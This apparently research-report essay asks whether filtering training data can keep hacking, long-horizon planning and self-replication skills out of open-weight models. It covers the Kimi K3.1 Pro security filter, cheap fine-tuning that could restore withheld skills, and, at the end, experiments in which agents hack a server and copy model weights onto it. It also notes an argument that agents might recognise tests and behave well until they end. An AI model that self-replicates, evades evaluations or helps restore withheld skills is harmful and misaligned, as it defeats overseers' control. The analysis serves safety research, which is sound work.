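O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked on hazardous biology but not on toxic text, and they conjecture that it works for knowledge but not for propensities. They use "knowledge" to mean facts relevant to science or engineering, which they expect to be filterable because such facts are precise and come from few documents. They count both toxicity and alignment with a particular set of principles as propensities. Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reached similar conclusions about knowledge, using models with up to 500 million parameters.

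No experiment has directly tested this hypothesis. The biology and toxicity results come from different models, filters and tests, so something other than the type of target could explain the difference.

It is also unclear how skills fit the hypothesis, which describes knowledge as both precise and rare in the training data. A skill can be one without the other. Long division is precise, since a single wrong step spoils the answer, but worked examples are common. Imitating an obscure poet takes few exact facts, but a model could learn it from only a handful of documents. Filtering removes documents, so rarity probably matters more than precision. Some skills might therefore be easy to filter out and others nearly impossible.

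### What makes a target filterable

Let $D$ be the training data and $R$ the part that the developer removes, so that $D \setminus R$ is what the model learns from. Let $P_X$ be the model's performance on the target and $P_W$ its performance on everything the developer wants to keep. The filter succeeds if

$$P_X(D \setminus R) \approx \text{chance} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_W(D \setminus R) \approx P_W(D)$$

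For this to happen, the target has to meet four conditions:

1. It is concentrated. The documents that teach it make up a small part of the data, so the developer can afford to lose them.
2. It is recognisable. A classifier cheap enough to run on the whole collection can find those documents.
3. It is separable. The same documents teach little else that the developer wants and that the model can't learn elsewhere.
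4. It is not derivable. The remaining data doesn't teach the target by another route.

Virology comes close to meeting all four conditions. A simple word search found the relevant documents, removing them barely changed general test scores, and the model didn't infer the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

Skills are harder to recognise than facts because they often have no distinctive vocabulary. A story about mending a boiler and a memoir about preparing a court case may both show how to recover when a step fails, yet share almost no nouns. A developer could use a language model to find such passages, but could not rely on the kind of word search that made filtering biology practical because it takes little compute.

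Filtering out one subject also weakens others, to varying degrees. *DETER* measures how much worse a filtered model predicts the correct answers to exam questions than an unfiltered one. In the largest model, removing the most medical fifth of the text raised the error by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on general subjects. Token filtering raised it by 3.04, 1.01 and 0.12. With both methods, the error rose about a third as much on biology as on medicine, and very little on general subjects because they don't depend much on medical text. Filtering out a skill that most subjects use, such as checking one's own work, would leave no comparable group of subjects almost unaffected.

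A developer can't tell whether a skill is concentrated or derivable just by reading the documents. A classifier ranks documents by subject, which is only a rough guide to what a model learns from them. According to *DETER*, the text that survives a filter still contains material that teaches the target skill along with wanted abilities, and stricter filtering removes more of both. To find out whether the skill is concentrated or derivable, researchers have to study which documents a model learns it from.

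### Tracing answers back to documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the documents behind factual answers with the documents behind simple mathematical reasoning. The direct method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see how its answer changes. That would take far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate the change without retraining. The influence of a document $x$ on an answer is

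$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_{\theta} f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $f$ is the log-probability that it gives the answer, $\mathcal{L}$ is its error on the document, and $H$ describes how the training error curves around the current weights. A document scores highly if learning from it would push the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

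The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and 5 million excerpts from their pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations.

The models' answers to factual questions mostly depended on a different set of documents for each question, and those documents often contained the answer. Among the 500 most influential excerpts, Ruis and colleagues found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero, even though some of the answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million excerpts.

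The models seemed to have learned a method for the mathematics. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others. Many of the influential documents showed how to do the calculation, for example in a short JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line. Documents that set out the method in code or mathematics were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge. The pattern mostly disappeared when they used similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning, so shared wording doesn't explain it.

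This makes a procedure harder to filter out than a fact. A developer can withhold a fact by finding the documents that state it, but withholding the method for finding a slope requires finding every demonstration of it, with any numbers and in any programming language. Many of these demonstrations are in material that the developer badly wants to keep. Text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, was about ten times as common among the most influential excerpts for reasoning as in the training data overall.

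Individual documents also mattered less for reasoning than for facts, so removing a few would probably change little. The difference was greater in the larger model. Ruis and colleagues note a related trend in Grosse and colleagues (2023), where larger models relied on text more abstractly related to what they write. If that applies to procedures in general, filtering them could become less effective as models grow, the reverse of what Rathi and Radford found for medicine.

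In the larger model, the most influential excerpts accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total influence on reasoning than on factual answers, which complicates the idea that facts come from a few documents and skills from many. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need many exposures to memorise a fact but only a few good demonstrations to learn a method. They also warn that the result could be noise, since the top document for one of the mathematical questions was unrelated to that question.

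The sample also covered only 2.5 billion tokens, so the documents that mattered most for reasoning might be rare ones outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so clearly relevant. A more serious limit here is that the study tested school mathematics, which is very different from running a project for several days.

Later work broadly supports the contrast. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites tracing studies in which models appear to memorise training data for knowledge but generalise from it for reasoning. This division is too neat, however, because the influential training examples for a factual answer sometimes don't state the fact and help only by teaching the model which kinds of names and relations go together.

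The tracing method has weaknesses. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked it by retraining small models. They trained one model on the full data and another on the data without any sentences that had a chosen property, such as a particular grammatical pattern. Comparing the two let them verify that a model learned the property from those sentences. They then tested whether influence functions picked out the same sentences. On average the methods found relevant examples, but those examples didn't always have the property.

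The documents that Ruis and colleagues found are therefore probably relevant, though some may have scored highly because of a shared feature such as layout. Influence functions also estimate the effect of removing one document at a time, which can differ from the effect of removing a whole group. Filters remove whole groups, so experiments that retrain a model on filtered data are better evidence.

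### Removing every example of a rule

Researchers have run many filtering experiments on grammar. Knowing when to write "himself" or "herself" is more like a skill than a fact, because a writer has to apply the rule to new sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues describe several studies that removed a grammatical pattern from the training text and then tested whether the model had learned it anyway.

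Models have often learned grammatical patterns that were filtered out of their training data. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually comes before a plural. Their models still learned that such phrases are acceptable, because the training text contained related constructions. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed a range of patterns from 83 million words of Wikipedia and also found that models could generalise from indirect evidence.

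Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for that indirect evidence with influence functions. For each of 15 patterns, they removed the most influential sentences that a filter for that pattern would have missed, and accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of sentences at random. A developer could in principle filter a skill in rounds, using influence functions after each round to find what the classifier missed. But ranking a full pretraining collection for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining, according to Ruis and colleagues, so this would work only on samples or small models.

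Oba and colleagues (2024) found the opposite when they added invented words to the training text. Their models learned how to use a word from sentences that showed the relevant pattern directly, but not from sentences that only implied it. There may be too little indirect evidence for a single new word, whereas a common construction has many related constructions that a model can learn from.

Facts appear harder to derive than grammar. Two studies from 2026 found that removing or anonymising mentions of particular people and places suppresses what models learn about them. However, Christoph and colleagues (2025) found that models could recall some facts without having seen any passage that mentioned both halves of the fact. They attribute this to related facts and to answers that are easy to guess. A model might guess that someone with a Polish name was born in Warsaw, but similar guesses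 won't reveal which mutation makes a virus spread.

The grammar experiments used small models and narrow patterns. A skill such as debugging is much broader, and a leading model trains on far more text from which it could infer the missing parts.

### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most complete account of filtering a skill in a leading model comes from Moonshot, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, making it more than 400 times as large as the models in the biology study. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

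*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that as Moonshot increased post-training, it noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

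Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model, working as an agent, receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the program run code the model has chosen, with the usual protections switched on. The table combines Maier's figures with the K3 score from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

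| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |

The share of the improvement that Moonshot withheld is

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

or about a sixth. The released model kept the other five-sixths.

Moonshot's explanation is that general coding and long-horizon debugging skills carried over. This is plausible because developing an exploit is much like fixing a bug. Both involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it might fail, trying something and changing the plan when it doesn't work. If Moonshot is right, hacking fails two of the four conditions, because the model could derive much of it from the remaining data and the company couldn't separate it from the coding ability it wanted to sell.

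The explanation is a little hard to reconcile with Moonshot's account of where the improvement came from. If security text and security tasks had been the main sources, removing them should have withheld more than a sixth of the improvement. Either the filter missed a lot of relevant material or general training contributed most of the improvement. Moonshot has released too little about its training data for outsiders to tell which.

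This is also not a clean test of pretraining filtering, because K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and Moonshot describes removing data only from the later stages. By then the model had probably been trained on a lot of text about software flaws. Rathi and Radford's medical filter worked much less well when it started late, so filtering K3's pretraining data as well might have withheld more of the skill. But it might have made little difference if reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks is enough to teach most of it.

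The test depends more on skill than on knowledge. The agent receives the source code and a hint, so it needs to know fewer facts, as did the filtered biology models when they could read the relevant abstract. The filter may therefore have removed more knowledge about hacking than the scores reflect, and a test in which the model had to find the flaw without help might have shown a bigger difference.

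### How much weight can the result bear?

The test was probably very small. K3's score of 33.3% matches 7 out of 21, the released model's 81.0% matches 17, and the unfiltered build's 90.5% matches 19. Constantin also reports 85.7% for an open model from DeepSeek, which matches 18. All four scores are unlikely to fit by chance, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that number.

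If it had 21, removing the security data lowered the model's score by two tasks. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the filter's real effect might be close to zero or much larger than a sixth. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is too big to dismiss as chance, so the finding that the released model improved greatly without the security data is much firmer than the estimate of how much the filter withheld.

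The test could also understate the effect. The unfiltered model solved nearly all the tasks, which left little room for it to show an advantage. Allowing three attempts also hides differences in reliability, because a model that succeeds on the first attempt gets the same score as one that needs all three.

Outside tests confirm that the released model is good at hacking, though not as good as the leading models. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in a July 2026 evaluation by British and American government testers, K3 was well below the leading models at developing exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

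The UK's AI Security Institute later tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and no earlier open-weight model had reached that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. The new networks had stronger security than the earlier ones, so the two evaluations can't serve as a before-and-after comparison. AISI also did not compare K3.1 Pro with Moonshot's unfiltered build, so its results don't measure the filter's effect.

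Moonshot has published no fine-tuning result, so the durability of the filter is unknown. An attacker trying to restore hacking skills would have some advantages over one trying to restore virology knowledge. The model already has most of the skill, published descriptions of software flaws are plentiful, and a program can check whether an exploit works, so reinforcement learning would not need expert graders. But retraining a model with 3 trillion weights takes far more hardware than retraining the small models in the biology study, and that requirement would stop many individuals.

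## Could long-horizon planning be filtered out?

Long-horizon planning probably couldn't be filtered out completely. A model can learn to plan from ordinary text, from recordings of agents at work and from practice in post-training. Only the recordings look easy to leave out without damaging much else. Leaving them out would probably make a released model a weaker agent, but related evidence suggests that a modest set of demonstrations could restore much of the skill. No published study seems to have tested this directly by removing planning or agent data from pretraining and then measuring how well the finished model works as an agent.

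### How long a task can agents finish?

The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, not the time the model spends. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

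$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

$P(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human $t$ amount of time, and $b$ sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a long task, since many workers could divide them up. A planning filter would have to prevent a model from learning to do something close to the debugging kind of task.

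METR updated its measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The leading models' horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a filter that cut a model's horizon to a tenth would put it about a year behind an unfiltered one.

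The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that increasing the horizon by the same factor is not equally hard at every length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a filter that cut the horizon from 5 hours to 30 minutes would have removed more ability than one that cut it from 30 minutes to 3.

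METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, which most jobs don't. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measurements with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A filtered agent could therefore do well on METR's tasks but poorly on messier work, or the reverse.

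### How small errors limit long tasks

A developer might not need to remove planning altogether, because a small loss of reliability makes a big difference over a long task. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. The chance of finishing is $p^n$, which falls to one half when

$$n=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

This assumes that the steps are independent, that each is equally likely to go wrong and that one mistake ruins the whole task.

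| Chance of getting a step right | Steps at which half of all tasks succeed | Chance of finishing a 10-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 17 | 66% |
| 99% | 69 | 90% |
| 99.8% | 346 | 98% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 99% |

If a filter lowered a model's per-step reliability from 99.9% to 99%, the model could handle tasks only a tenth as long, but it would still finish nine out of ten short tasks. This is probably the most promising form of filtering, since the model would be useful for everyday jobs but bad at long projects.

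The same arithmetic helps an attacker trying to undo the filter. Raising reliability from 99% back to 99.9% would restore the whole horizon, and this might not require retraining. If scaffolding could detect every failed step and let the model retry it once, a step would fail only when both attempts did. Reliability would rise from 99% to 99.99%, and the halfway point from 69 steps to about 6,900.

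Real retries help less than this, because a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. METR found that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that a model always fails. Checks also miss some errors, although in software a failed test often reveals an error.

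A constant risk of failure fits the data fairly well. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing per minute of human task time. The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several shapes of decline across 36 model and task combinations, and a constant proportional loss fitted best in 28. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length and then dropped sharply.

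Toby Ord later changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Researchers describe this with the curve

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of getting through a task of length $t$, $s$ sets the scale, and a $\kappa$ below 1 means that the risk falls with time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. If a filter doubled the risk at every moment, the 50% horizon would shrink by a factor of $2^{1/\kappa}$, which is between 2.2 and 3.2, compared with 2 for a constant risk. Long tasks would be even more sensitive to small losses than the table suggests.

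However, the risk might not fall during a task. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, each with a constant risk, the attempts that last longest will mostly be on easy tasks. The average risk will then seem to fall even though it never changes within any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that data like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations. A developer wanting to know how a filter affects long tasks would have to record where each attempt goes wrong.

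### What models learn from ordinary text

People usually write with some purpose, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns about purposes. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can infer what a writer probably believes and wants, and that this affects how the model continues the text. For example, a model can better predict the next paragraph of a tenant's letter about a leaking roof if it represents that the tenant wants a repair before winter and has already phoned twice. It can use the same representation to write a letter in which each sentence serves that aim.

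Andreas bases this claim on a survey of earlier findings and describes the models of 2022 as error-prone. Choosing sentences to suit a purpose is also much easier than keeping a project going for a week. The claim still suggests that removing every trace of planning would mean deleting most letters, instructions, arguments and computer programs, leaving very little useful text.

A narrower filter could target accounts of long efforts, such as engineers' reports on how a system failed, long discussions of a software bug, or the full history of changes to a program. A classifier could probably find many of these. But models also learn from them how software works and why experiments fail, so removing them would make a model worse at tasks unrelated to autonomy. The filter would also leave the short examples of planning in the data.

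Some of the abilities an agent needs don't come from any particular kind of document. According to the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), tool use and long-horizon planning require the ability to learn from examples in the prompt and to combine familiar pieces in new ways. Both abilities come from large-scale pretraining in general. A developer could weaken them by training a smaller model on less text, but that would weaken the model's other abilities too.

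Limiting how much text a model can handle at once looks easier than filtering, but it would only hinder long tasks, not prevent them permanently. An agent on a long task builds up a long record of actions and results, and *APTBench* (2025), which tests the agentic potential of base models, found that the ability to handle long texts affects their scores. However, a user can extend the limit by mathematically adjusting how the model tracks word positions, and scaffolding can replace old parts of the record with a summary.

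### Leaving out recordings of agents

Developers increasingly add agent transcripts to late pretraining or mid-training. A transcript records an agent's reasoning, each action it took and what happened next. Transcripts are much easier to filter than ordinary planning text, because developers usually collect them separately and they have a distinctive format.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. A base model can't follow instructions the way an assistant does, so the researchers had it continue a log of an agent at work. The log began with three steps from another model. The base model then wrote its reasoning and a command, a program ran the command and added the result to the log, and the cycle repeated for up to 30 steps. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems in open-source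 software. To solve one, the model has to edit the code so that it passes a set of tests.

Qin and colleagues applied this to saved versions of a 30-billion-parameter model they had trained themselves. The training data included agent transcripts only from the third stage onwards. The table gives the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt.

| Point in training | Longest text in training (tokens) | Transcripts in the data | Problems solved |
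|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | 8,000 | No | 10.2% |
| Two-thirds through stage 3 | 32,000 | Yes | 23.0% |
| End of stage 3 | 32,000 | Yes | 27.3% |
| End of stage 4 | 128,000 | Yes | 30.0% |
| End of stage 5 | 256,000 | Yes | 30.7% |

By the end of stage 2, 97% of the model's tool calls were already valid, but only 36% of its attempts produced a change that could be applied to the code. After stage 3, that figure rose to 64%, and the model also tested its work more often and repeated itself less.

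These results are the best available evidence that a developer could withhold some agentic skill by choosing what data to train on. Between the middle and the end of stage 3, the share of problems solved rose by 4.4 points, while the average on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by only 0.09. If transcripts caused the gain, leaving them out would weaken the model only slightly in other areas.

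But the experiment can't show that they did. Stage 3 also introduced longer texts, and the stage 2 model had to work at lengths well beyond those it had trained on. Some of its failures may have come from losing track of the log rather than from not knowing how to proceed. Agentic skill also grew without any transcripts. In the last third of stage 1, the share of problems solved rose by 2.2 points, while scores on the ordinary tests again barely changed.

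A cleaner experiment would train two models on texts of the same length, one with transcripts and the other with an equal amount of ordinary code. Researchers would test both on agentic tasks, then fine-tune them on increasing numbers of demonstrations to see how many the filtered model needs to catch up. A stricter filter could also remove tutorials and project histories from the filtered model's data. This seems feasible at the model size Qin and colleagues used, although testing time horizons of several days would require a far more capable model.

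### Leaving out practice

Post-training adds a lot to what an agent can do. Qin and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of two openly released models. The share of problems solved rose from 34% to 49% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 38% to 74% for MiMo-V2.5. The post-trained versions ran in different scaffolding from the base versions, which may account for some of the difference.

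The biggest improvements were in the skills that matter most over a long task. After a failed test, Qwen's base version made a valid new change 32% of the time, and its finished version 64%. MiMo's base version explicitly submitted an answer in 27% of its attempts, and its finished version in 89%. Base models can often predict what an agent does next, but they are unreliable at recovering from mistakes and ending the task.

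The fine-tuning data for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, includes transcripts of online research, software engineering and terminal work. Its developers found that training on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its tools, while mixing in general examples of reasoning and following instructions produced a much better agent. So even agent training relies on general skills that nobody would want to remove.

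*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested which kinds of fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning tasks produce good agents. Every fine-tuning run started from the same family of models, so the results don't show how much pretraining contributed. The data, the method of preparing it and the trained models are all public. A developer could leave all such material out of a released model's training, but anyone who downloaded the model could then train it on that material.

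Reinforcement learning is harder to filter because the model learns largely from its own attempts. A developer can choose which tasks the model practises, but allowing only short ones would probably weaken its coding, which is a large part of why people use agents. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that leaving out only the worrying tasks isn't enough, because practice on the other tasks carries over to them.

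### How much training restores the skill?

A few dozen demonstrations can greatly improve a model that is already a fairly good agent. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights, on 78 examples. These were full records of four PhD students working with GPT-5 on programming and research tasks, including mistakes and corrections, until each task succeeded. On AgencyBench, a set of long tasks with several parts, the model's average score rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised it only to 47.8%.

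The examples averaged 42,400 tokens, so the whole set came to about 3.3 million tokens. By the same arithmetic as for the biology attack, one pass through them takes at most 7 exaFLOPs, which costs about $23. Training would have taken more than one pass, but computing power would not be the main obstacle for a well-equipped group.

The gain may be smaller than it looks. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and one of them, building the board game Gomoku in several stages, is also the example that Xiao and colleagues use to illustrate their queries. On other tests, without tools, the average rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. The demonstrations seem to have taught GLM-4.5 to use abilities it already had, so the result is weak evidence of how they would affect a model that never acquired them.

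In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had almost stopped using tools after its developers trained it on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Its accuracy on a general test of tool calls had fallen from 89.4% to nearly zero. Chung and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 100 transcripts of an agent searching a library of theorems, and its accuracy rose back to 83.8%, although none of the transcripts involved the kinds of tools in the test.

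The skill had been suppressed rather than removed, so this is closer to undoing unlearning than to undoing a filter. It still suggests that an attacker restoring tool use may be able to start with whatever demonstrations are easiest to get, whereas restoring virology knowledge requires text about virology.

A model that rarely shows the habits needed for long reasoning may also need only a little extra training to acquire them. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four of these habits: checking results, backing out of dead ends, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models that showed them at the start improved more through reinforcement learning. Models that initially lacked them also improved substantially after a small amount of fine-tuning instilled the habits.

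Missing habits do hold back reinforcement learning, so this finding supports withholding, but only as long as nobody fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning added the habits easily. However, these models had been trained on unfiltered text, which probably included many examples of people checking their work. A model trained without such examples might need more than a small amount of fine-tuning.

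The strongest evidence for withholding comes from a study in which the researchers controlled all the training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights on invented arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers used problems with up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other, and they varied the number of two-operation problems.

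All the models then received the same reinforcement learning, with half the problems from each setting. The models failed to transfer their skill to the second setting if it had made up 0% or 0.1% of their pretraining data, but at 1% they learned to solve even its hardest problems. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward, and a model pretrained on no examples from a setting may not produce any there.

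A filter would have to be extremely thorough to get the share of planning text below that threshold. Suppose a fifth of the training text teaches planning and a filter catches 98% of it, as the blocklist for hazardous biology did on labelled documents. The missed text would still make up about 0.5% of what remained, between the share at which reinforcement learning failed and the share at which it worked. A planning filter would probably miss more, since it couldn't rely on distinctive words. The threshold might also depend on the amount of planning text rather than its share. In this experiment, 1% was about 100 million tokens, which would be 0.01% of a trillion-token collection.

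The 1% contained only the easiest problems. If planning works the same way, removing accounts of long projects won't help much while accounts of short ones remain, because reinforcement learning can combine what the model learned from short plans with what it knows about longer chains of reasoning.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models only on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations made the models better at problems with 15 to 20, which they had almost never solved before. This training worked best on tasks just beyond what the model could already do. An attacker could therefore start with short tasks and lengthen them as the model improved. The researchers recommend a similar approach to developers, with regular checks of which tasks have come within reach.

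Arithmetic problems are far simpler than real projects, and tiny models may need more exposure than large ones. The experiment on settings also tested only reinforcement learning. An attacker could first fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which might provide the exposure that pretraining lacked. Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest this could work, but nobody seems to have tried it on a model pretrained without any examples of planning.

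An attacker wouldn't have to write the demonstrations from scratch. *OpenThoughts-Agent* offers a collection, and Xiao and colleagues compared their examples with three other public collections. Good demonstrations of week-long tasks would be harder to find because each takes so long to produce and check. But anyone with a capable agent could use it to generate transcripts, then keep the successful ones.

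### Building a system that doesn't act

Some researchers would avoid agency through the design of the whole system, not just its training data. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. To keep it from becoming an agent, they would train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They also consider limiting it to counterfactual queries, which ask what would be true in a hypothetical situation.

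Unlike a filtered model, a Scientist AI could read everything, including accounts of long projects, so it wouldn't lose useful knowledge. Its developers would leave out the training that rewards a system for completing tasks. Qin and colleagues' comparison gives this approach some support, since the finished models were much better than the base models at recovering from failure and completing the work. Many valuable uses, such as suggesting explanations for an experimental result, don't require the system to act.

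In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues made a related case about long-term planning agents, which choose plans according to how well they serve a goal over a long period. They argued that no test could establish that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind was safe, because it might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. They concluded that governments should not allow developers to build such agents and should control the resources needed to make them. Filtering instead tries to limit what a model can do once others have it.

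The main objection to a non-agentic design is that scaffolding can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a skilled engineer would do next and carrying out the answer. The predictor doesn't need a goal, because the scaffolding supplies one. Bengio and colleagues hope that a Scientist AI could eventually help people build superintelligent systems more safely. To help with that, it would need to know a lot about what a skilled researcher would do next.

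Qin and colleagues' method is a loop of this kind. Without any change to its weights, their best base model solved 39% of the software problems on a single attempt and 62% within eight attempts. The results depended heavily on the scaffolding. On a sample of 100 problems, the same base model solved 4% when it had to write everything in a rigid data format and 33% when it could mix ordinary prose with simple tags. A developer who tested a supposedly non-agentic model with only the first format would badly underestimate what other people could do with it.

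This evidence doesn't show that a pure predictor could manage a long project. The attempts lasted no more than 30 steps, each log started with three steps from a trained assistant, and the public models' pretraining data may have included agent transcripts. The version of Qin and colleagues' own model trained without such transcripts solved only about 10%.

A non-agentic system is therefore easier to defend when it stays on the developer's computers. The developer can restrict what users ask, watch for programs that feed the answers back in, and cut off anyone who runs one. Those controls would no longer work if the weights were released. A user could run the loop without supervision and, if the predictor was bad at recovering from mistakes, fine-tune it on demonstrations of agents recovering well.

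## Could the skills needed for self-replication be filtered out?

Self-replication looks easier to filter out than planning. It requires several abilities, so a developer might prevent it by withholding only one. Some of the relevant text also uses distinctive technical language that a filter could detect. But most of the work is ordinary software administration, which people want models to do well. A filter could most easily target the ability to break into other computers, but an agent can sometimes replicate without it.

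### Testing the steps one at a time

To copy itself, an AI system has to obtain resources, mainly a computer powerful enough to run it. It also has to obtain its own weights, start a working copy on the new computer and keep that copy running. AISI tests these four abilities with RepliBench, which contains 20 kinds of simplified task. In some, the model has to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing time from a cloud provider.

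According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 kinds of task. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The leading models were better at getting money and computing power than at setting up a copy of themselves and keeping access to the computer it ran on.

RepliBench scores each ability separately, so these results don't show that a model could complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems still couldn't combine such abilities over long periods in the real world. Later that year, models completed the whole sequence in experiments, although the researchers had made the conditions easy.

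### Testing the whole chain

Researchers at Fudan University had claimed success much earlier. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told agents to replicate themselves on the computer they were already using. An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5.

Critics thought the study proved very little. The agent didn't have to acquire a computer or get past any security. It only had to copy files, start programs and fix errors over about 30 steps, which language models already did fairly well. METR's definition of autonomous replication also requires an agent to earn money and use it to get more computing power, and the study tested neither.

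*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) added the step of breaking into another computer. Each agent had to take control of a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its scaffolding onto it, and start the copy. The Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

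| Model | Took control of the server | Put the weights on it | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
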